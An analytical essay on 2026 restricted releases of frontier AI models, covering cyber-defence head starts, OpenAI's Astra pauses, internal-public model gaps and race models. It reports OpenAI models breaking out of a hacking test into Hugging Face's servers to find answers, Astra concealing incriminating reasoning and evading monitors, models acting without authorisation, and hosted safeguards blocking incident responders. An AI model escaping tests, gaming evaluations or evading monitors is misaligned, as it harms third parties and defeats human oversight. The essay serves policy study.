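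A patch protects a system only once it is installed, but Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix. The only specific loss that Anthropic says the model helped to prevent did not involve a patch. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account.

### Who was left out

The first 50 partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and Anthropic did not add many more until 2 June, eight weeks after the launch. The company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but it has only about 200 partners.

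The programme reached more organisations than the number of partners suggests, though, because many partners maintain software that others use. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The worst-placed defenders were probably those whose software no partner maintained, such as a hospital with a system written for it by a small local firm. These defenders could search their software for vulnerabilities with a public model, but it lacked the capabilities that Anthropic had withheld.

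How much time the partners had depends on which attackers they were worried about. On 30 April, 23 days after the launch, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. A newer version of Mythos Preview later did better and, according to AISI, became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

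GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, though, so the open-weight GLM-5.3 was a much better substitute for criminals, at least for building browser exploits. GLM-5.3's developer released the weights at the end of August, about 20 weeks after Glasswing began, which was less than the 168-day (24-week) window in Landolt's model. A water company that joined on 2 June had only about 12 weeks before the release, which might be enough to fix urgent flaws but hardly enough to replace old equipment.

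In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. For the narrower skill of writing exploits, a competing model without safeguards appeared in about three months.

### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July to deal with the flood of findings. It collects reports of software flaws from industry and government, coordinates checks on whether they are real, and decides which need attention first. It is also meant to keep organisations from scanning the same code. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says the Treasury houses it and open-source providers take part. Officials also plan to use Mythos to look for flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

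A shared list of priorities could help a maintainer who receives fifty reports and has time for five. The other flaws would still need patches, however, and a clearinghouse that also searches for flaws could lengthen the backlog. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, noted that the system was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it.

Gold Eagle had begun to take in reports when the White House announced it, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the reported flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also notes this, and treats the clearinghouse as evidence that an institution exists, not that it has reduced harm. Gold Eagle also opened late, 14 weeks after Glasswing began, when partners had already found thousands of flaws. A government that expects another jump in capability could set up such a system beforehand,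 because sorting reports does not require access to the withheld model.

### When safeguards blocked the defenders

The July intrusion at Hugging Face tested a different part of restricted release, the safeguards on models that the public can already use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

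Hugging Face's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. The safeguards on hosted models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests to read the attack records, so the security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days and did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that a company under attack cannot have tools that block it from examining the evidence, and that open models let the company work without asking permission. His business depends on open models, but the problem he described was real. A safeguard that normally works well can block defenders during an emergency, when they have no time to apply for an exemption.

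OpenAI found that its own models, not criminals, had carried out the attack. They had broken out of an internal hacking test and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that it had never released. Publishing that model's weights would not have prevented the intrusion, and ordinary customers' access to hosted models did not cause it. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent such an intrusion if the developer fails to contain the model.

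One incident is also not enough to establish how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, which seems sensible for those who can afford the hardware. Developers could help defenders who can't by approving incident-response teams for exemptions before an attack starts.

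### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's delays in August and September had less to do with giving defenders time to repair software. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this late stage of training, a model learns from rewards. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

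*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had already held back a finished model in April, so that is true only if it means slowing development. The security executive Nick Mo objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that open-weight models had similar capabilities and that criminals were already using versions without safeguards. He may well have been right about the criminals, but open-weight models do not seem to have been as capable as Astra. Even Kimi K3, whose weights had been out for less than two weeks, was far behind the best US models of July, and Astra was stronger than those.

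The pause kept OpenAI's largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring required computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and described how the company had used the time. When researchers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that imitated the circumstances of the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, though OpenAI probably made some of them before August.

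An attacker may get past a 91.5% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other defences, including filters outside the model and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be lower. But one of those defences had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try.

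OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received it first and paying customers were due to follow within days. Defenders can't repair much in a few days. The more important restriction was on Astra's advanced hacking skills, which OpenAI made available to a small group of testers and planned to extend to more defenders later. The company acknowledged that its safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work.

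Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would do things nobody had authorised. Holding back a model that might cause damage by itself prevents that damage, unless customers switch to a rival's model with the same fault. This benefit does not depend on how soon criminals can find a substitute.

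### What Astra could do without its safeguards

In December, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

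The typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons a real attack would be harder. No human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

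An earlier outside test was more reassuring. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, and AISI's configuration error may explain part of the difference. It is still uncomfortable that the same model looked considerably more dangerous three months after its release. OpenAI hosts Astra, so it can at least tighten the safeguards.

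AISI's result also shows how much now depends on those safeguards. In April, Anthropic protected the public mainly by restricting access to Mythos Preview. By December, anyone could pay to use a more capable model, and filters, refusals and monitoring kept its most dangerous skills out of reach. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as they did in AISI's earlier study, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills between January and April 2027. That lag may not hold after such a large jump in capability, but defenders would be unwise to plan on having much longer.

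### What a proper test would need

To find out whether a restricted release reduced harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian ones is a start, but the two sets of firms differ in many ways besides access. Comparing partners that joined in April with similar organisations that joined in June would be fairer. These groups would still not be perfectly matched, because Anthropic chose the April partners partly for the importance of their software.

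Anthropic could run a better experiment with its backlog. In May, it had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported, so some had to wait regardless. It could report the most dangerous first and choose the order of the rest at random. Researchers could then compare flaws reported early with similar flaws reported late to see how much sooner the early group was patched and whether attackers exploited fewer of them.

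Researchers should measure speed as the time until most users have installed a patch. Browser makers can count how many people run each version. For hospital equipment or factory controls, researchers would probably have to survey the owners or scan the internet for old versions.

Averted attacks are the hardest to count because they leave no record. The rate at which outsiders rediscover flaws gives a rough upper limit on their number. At the 5.7% a year in the RAND study, outsiders would have found about 36 of the 629 patched flaws within a year. If AI has raised the rate to 50%, they would have found about 315. Anthropic's ledger could help narrow this range because it records when Anthropic knew about each flaw. Researchers could measure how often attackers exploit listed flaws that are still unpatched, then apply that rate to similar flaws that maintainers have fixed. The number of averted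 attacks would be smaller than this estimate, because an attacker who finds one flaw patched may use another.

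## Can delaying public release make the long-run risk worse?

Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview more than three months before the public could use a model of its class. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that such delays may do more harm than good. It tentatively advises against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The post is mainly about two dangers: a misaligned AI seizing power for its own ends, and a small group of people seizing power with an AI's help.

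### The argument, step by step

The post describes AI development as a loop. A company uses a new model internally, and the model helps its researchers build a stronger one. The company then releases the stronger model. If that model is both able and inclined to seize power, it does so. If not, it goes to work on the next model, and the loop starts again. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model that does the research determines what its successor will aim for.
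2. A model could seize power more easily after a public release than from inside the company, so the visible disaster would probably come after a release.
3. By then it would be too late to prevent the disaster, because an earlier model would already have settled the successor's aims.
4. Delaying only the public release therefore leaves the main danger in place.
5. During the delay, the public, outside researchers and governments know less about what AI can do, and have weaker AI tools themselves.

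The post gives several reasons to doubt that the company could withhold the dangerous model forever. The model might pass its safety tests by hiding its aims, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful. The model might also escape, or thieves might copy its weights.

Even if the first four steps are right, they show only that delaying public release is not enough. The claim that delay makes the long-run risk worse depends on the fifth step.

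The first step is also uncertain. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) summarises their November report, which found that the company's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Models therefore help build their successors, but a model can speed up research without passing on its aims. The post gives no real example of a model passing on its aims, and instead uses *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one misaligned model builds another.

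### Misuse now and misuse later

*Beware delaying public deployment* treats misuse by people separately, and its verdict changes with the period.

| Period | Effect of delay on misuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Lowers it | Attackers do not yet have the model. |
| Medium term | Unclear | Public use reveals risks and equips more defenders. |
| Long term | Probably raises it | The worst threats may come from technologies that future AI invents, so society's general handling of AI matters more than particular defences. |

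The near term here means weeks to months, and the other two together might cover one to five years.

The post rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. But it bases that conclusion on whether a model poses a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic restricted Mythos to prevent much smaller harms, roughly on the scale of a wave of hospital hacks. The post's conclusion is therefore little evidence about whether the delay was good for software security.

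The post also describes a strategy that might reduce misuse more than prompt release would. Developers could permanently keep public models well behind their internal ones, so that defenders with special access always had much better tools than attackers. This would be expensive and take discipline. If a developer gave in and released a much stronger model, the public would have little experience with anything like it.

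### What outsiders cannot see

The gap between AI companies' internal and public models appears to have been large in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

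Anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Whether internal-only use makes sense depends on why a model is unsafe to release. If the worry is criminal misuse, a company can reasonably let its own staff use the model under supervision while the public waits. If the company can't control the model, its own computers may be the worst place to run it, because the model could interfere with research or security there. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which doesn't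 address internal use.

Outsiders can learn about a model without being able to use it, as they did from Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access". These evaluators can study things that no customer sees, such as how the company monitors its models.

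But outside evaluators depend on the company's permission. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the company's pace, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own research. That may be a good reason, but the redaction left other researchers unable to judge how convincing the finding was. A public model is easier to check because thousands of people can run their own tests on it and compare results.

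### Larger jumps and unused computing power

A delay can also make more change arrive at once. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one unit a month. If every model reaches the public four months late, the public still sees one unit of improvement a month. If the company instead releases nothing for four months and then releases its newest model, the public gets four units in a day, and schools, employers and security teams have to adjust to all of it together.

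A steady four-month lag avoids this jump, but the gap grows when progress speeds up. If the pace rises from one unit a month to two, the public would be eight units behind instead of four. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, a delay of a given length now leaves the public about twice as far behind as it used to.

Releases by other developers can make the jump smaller. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the best publicly available models kept improving during Anthropic's delay. The problem would be worse if all the leading developers held back and then released at the same time.

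Delaying training can cause a jump in a different way, because new chips keep arriving while a developer waits and it can use them all when it resumes. Researchers call this unused stock of computing power a hardware overhang. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold a year (an invented rate), a developer would have about 17% more after a six-week pause and four times as much after a year. Delaying only the public release creates no such overhang, because training continues, but finished models accumulate unreleased.

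AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities for what happens after a developer pauses for six weeks. Progress might resume at its old rate, so everything afterwards happens six weeks later. Or the developer might catch up to where it would have been, so progress jumps when the pause ends and there is no lasting delay. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

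*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a developer could catch up completely. It models an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The time horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve the algorithms. In this model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

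A developer that left its chips idle would therefore have more chips when it resumed but would have missed many experiments. One that paused only its largest training run could keep experimenting and would probably catch up faster. The model's assumptions rule out an acceleration driven by software alone, which worries many advocates of a slowdown. There is little direct evidence either way, because no leading developer has paused for long and then resumed.

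### Who gets to use the strongest models

*Beware delaying public deployment* also argues that public release spreads power by giving many people access to advanced AI. Some insiders in Axios's report favoured nearly the opposite. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes their idea as limiting outsiders to business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing the models' full capabilities. Outsiders would still get some benefits, such as new medicines, but the company would decide which fields advanced, and only its staff could use the full model for any purpose.

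However, a developer that sells access to a hosted model spreads its use but keeps control. The developer can cut off any customer and keep a stronger model for itself. Publishing the weights would spread control too, but nobody could undo it. A public hosted release therefore probably does only a little to limit the power of a company that is using stronger internal models to build even better ones. It is more help to a government department or newspaper that needs good AI tools to check what the company is doing.

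Withholding a model may also free computing power. A company with fewer customers to serve can run more experiments, which would speed up the loop described in the post, but it would also earn less money for new chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that companies might be legally required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers.

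### What a company learns from real use

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, its term for releasing gradually stronger models and learning from how people use each one. Since 2023, the company has argued that laboratory tests cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model. It also argues that small, frequent releases give society time to adapt. The argument relies on the kind of learning Gans modelled, which comes only through adoption.

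Laboratory tests could easily miss problems like the refusals that hampered Hugging Face's investigators. A test that counted refusals of requests containing attack commands might have scored the same behaviour as a success.

A developer that delays public release can still learn a lot about a model's abilities from a small group of testers. These testers are probably better than the public at finding out what the model can do at worst. AISI, for example, tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not do. But the developer learns much less about what people try to do with the model and where the safeguards get in their way than it would from public use.

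Iterative deployment also depends on each step being small enough that mistakes can be fixed. OpenAI itself made an exception for Astra's most advanced hacking skills, which it initially gave only to a small group of testers.

### Faster rivals and harm that nobody can repair

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the biggest drawback of public release may be its effect on other developers' research. Rivals can use a public model to automate their work or train their models on its answers. Both make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and shrink the leading developer's advantage. The AI Futures Project relies on the same effect when it argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

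The post gives no numbers to support its guess that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback. In the earlier example, a rival needs seven months alone or five with a public model to distil, so immediate release speeds up the rival by two months. Two months may not matter much today, but they could matter a great deal just before AI could take over most AI research, when the leader would have the most use for extra time. The post suggests blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun to attempt. Such filters will probably be hard to get right, because much AI research looks like ordinary programming.

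Some misuse would also cause irreversible harm. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, thinks there is a real risk that AI-designed viruses will wipe out most of humanity in the next ten or twenty years. This is one commentator's opinion, but even a much smaller risk would be a serious objection to learning through use. A society can learn from a bad month of ransomware and prepare better for the next one, but it might not recover from such a pandemic.

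Delay prevents such a disaster only if people use the time to build lasting protection, such as better screening of DNA orders. Otherwise it postpones the disaster. Refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders little, as the post also notes, so releasing a model with those functions blocked is probably better than withholding the whole model, provided the filters work. If they don't yet work, waiting until they do is one of the easiest delays to justify.

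### Delaying release, research use or training

A developer worried about what its models do inside the company has better options than delaying their release.

| What the developer delays | What continues | Effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Staff use the new model, including to build its successor. | It widens. |
| Use of the new model in AI research | Research continues with older models. | It narrows if the public gets the new model in the meantime. |
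| Training of the next model | Research continues, as do sales of existing models. | It can narrow, because the company has no newer model to itself. |

If a company waits long enough before using each new model for research, the public gets the model before the company's researchers can use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap". This gap would give society more warning and delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor.

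*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends this order for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. It acknowledges that companies can learn about a model's alignment by using it themselves first, but favors doing so in settings with lower stakes than AI research. A company could start with routine office work, for example.

Releasing a model to the public first would be reckless if its developer could not control it. The post suggests that even training a model might be too risky if the model would be unacceptably dangerous both inside and outside the company, because it could escape or persuade people to release it. This is consistent with the view of the employees in Axios's report who wanted to stop training new models.

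### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed all three. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and that no security incident prompted the change (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The Associated Press (via WSOC-TV) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

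Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to do research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

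These measures partly offset each other in their effects on the gap. Anthropic's researchers can use a new model to build its successor after day 14, but the public has to wait until the classifiers improve. If that takes two months, the researchers have the model to themselves for about six weeks. The gap would be negative only if the public release came within the 14 days.

Critics found the measures too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the car to stop. In a scenario he calls optimistic, self-improving AI still needs six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

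Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training starts. It concedes one piece of supporting evidence, that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing in October. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is likely real, but outsiders still can't judge whether Anthropic will resume at the right time.

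### A six-week delay worth two to three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure comes from the group's AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how it predicts one of them, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires, counting better algorithms as extra computing power.

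The group prefers to estimate that amount from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers. It measures how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extends the trend. For example, if engineers now work three times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 2, and after one doubling they will work five times as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the automation of AI research among the things that change how fast effective compute grows in the model, along with trends in human labour and computing power.

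The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic delays only one training run. The next model may well arrive six weeks late, but Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they have. Losing 2 to 3 days over a 42-day delay is equivalent to slowing research by about 5% to 7% during that time. In AI Impacts' terms, the forecast assumes that the company will catch up almost completely.

The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic maintained the wait while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37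 days. Even a 60-day wait, which is closer to what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by only about four months. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

These numbers all come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The ranking of the measures seems more reliable than the number of days. As long as AI does a large share of the research, a rule that slows research each time a new model appears should gain more time than a single late training run would.

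Time gained by delay may also be more useful later. The AI Futures Project would most like to slow down when AI is doing most AI research, because the risks are greater then and better AI is available for safety work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post on a personal blog, warns that a pause that ends before then may not lengthen that period and could shorten it. It argues instead for limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives.

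Amodei used to think that an early slowdown made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that in 2023 it was never clear what anyone would do with the extra time, since the models of the day were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that people can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, none of the November measures comes close to gaining a year.

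The training pause itself gained less than a week, but its value also depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If that work prevents a single theft of weights, it could delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months.

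## How does competition between developers change the choice?

A developer that waits while its rivals keep working may lose its lead. How much that matters depends on what it gained from being first.

### Three advantages of being first

A lead over competitors can give a developer commercial, strategic and protective advantages. The commercial advantage is that the first company to sell a capability can win customers who then build their own products on it and find it hard to switch. The strategic advantage is influence over laws, norms and the habits of other developers. The protective advantage is time to prepare defences before attackers have the capability, which is the adaptation buffer from the leader's point of view.

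| Advantage | Effect of delaying public release | Effect of delaying training |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | The developer loses sales, and perhaps customers for good. | It loses later sales if a rival's next model arrives first. |
| Strategic | It may gain influence at first, but loses it if it stops looking like a leader. | It risks its place among the leaders. |
| Protective | It uses up its head start, which helps only if defenders get access or a warning. | It loses the head start if a less careful rival arrives first. |

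Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos-class models from general sale between February and June (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). This was one of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's conduct on AI legislation, and Amodei listed the decisions in his reply.

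He was defending his company, so he had a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did come close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills during those months. The lead Anthropic gave up was mostly commercial, because its staff kept using the model for research and rivals had no public version to distil.

The delay may even have helped Anthropic strategically. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, an opinion column published while the model was restricted, reports that the company was briefing the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, about the risks. The columnist also expected the model's power to help repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. Anthropic would probably lose this kind of influence if the delay were long. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one careful company raises standards for the rest,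 and he says it works only if that company is at the frontier.

### Why racing teams take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

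A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

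s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams means less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
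|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so the risk is higher when the two teams are close in capability.

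Both results have exceptions. When μ is high, capability matters much more than risk-taking. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. When μ and enmity are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

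*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a similar situation on people. The 2026 experiment paired anonymous participants, who played rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development over at least five rounds. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. Players in an online game risk much less than a company does, but the result suggests that a leader's delay may reduce the pressure on companies that are behind to develop unsafely, because it lets them catch up. The delay could also affect their safety choices by making the race closer.

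### When visible progress makes restraint easier

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and find that visible progress helps. In their model, society's ability to handle AI improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what society can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

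In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader stops some distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. This works partly because each firm can see when the other breaks away and can respond. A gap between internal and public models leaves the public less informed, and it also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its model until deployment can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

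Leading AI developers make many choices over years, so this model seems to fit them better. The older result may still apply near the end of a race, when no developer expects to have time to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and their equations show how much danger such firms would accept. If the risk of disaster is constant beyond the safe level, two level firms that have just reached it earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever only if

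λ ≥ (1 − g) × G

where λ is the yearly rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and G is how fast both firms' profits grow if they race. Suppose that racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety moves at half the firms' top speed. Both firms would then earn more by racing even if the chance of disaster were 9% a year. People outside the firms would presumably disagree. For a middle range of risks, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, so what each firm expects of the other can decide which one happens.

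*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Too early for society, or too late

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how two competing firms choose a release date. Each firm's product improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market and the other gets the rest. Both would like to wait, but each fears that the other will go first, so they release as soon as leading with a poor product is as profitable as following with a good one.

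In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Two competing firms release when the product reaches 32% of its highest possible quality, while a monopolist would wait until 91%, close to the social optimum of 93%. By the same formula, a third firm would bring the release forward to about 16%. Qi calls this a concentration paradox because the competition that antitrust authorities want to encourage makes early release more likely.

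Qi assumes that a better product does less harm. That is reasonable for safeguards, which usually improve with time, but not for dual-use capabilities. An AI model that spends six more months in development may be better at breaking into hospital networks. Qi's result is therefore a reason to expect rushed safety work, but it doesn't show that later release is safer in general.

Competition also shortens staged releases. The more a firm gains by being first, the more it loses during each month of limited access. A compulsory waiting period could backfire if firms have to freeze their models when it starts, because they would submit worse models earlier to keep their place in the queue. Qi notes that this problem disappears if firms can keep improving their models while they wait.

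Some events fit the theory. Four leading developers released major models within two weeks of each other in November 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Yet Anthropic began its four-month hold on Mythos that same month. Competition seems to have made the company unwilling to commit to pausing in advance, but it did not prevent this costly delay.

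A developer can also wait too long. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that even brief exclusive knowledge can be profitable, for example to someone who trades on knowing first that a technology works. The owner of a flaw-finding model could charge a few large customers a high price for access, or keep the model to itself to speed up its own research.

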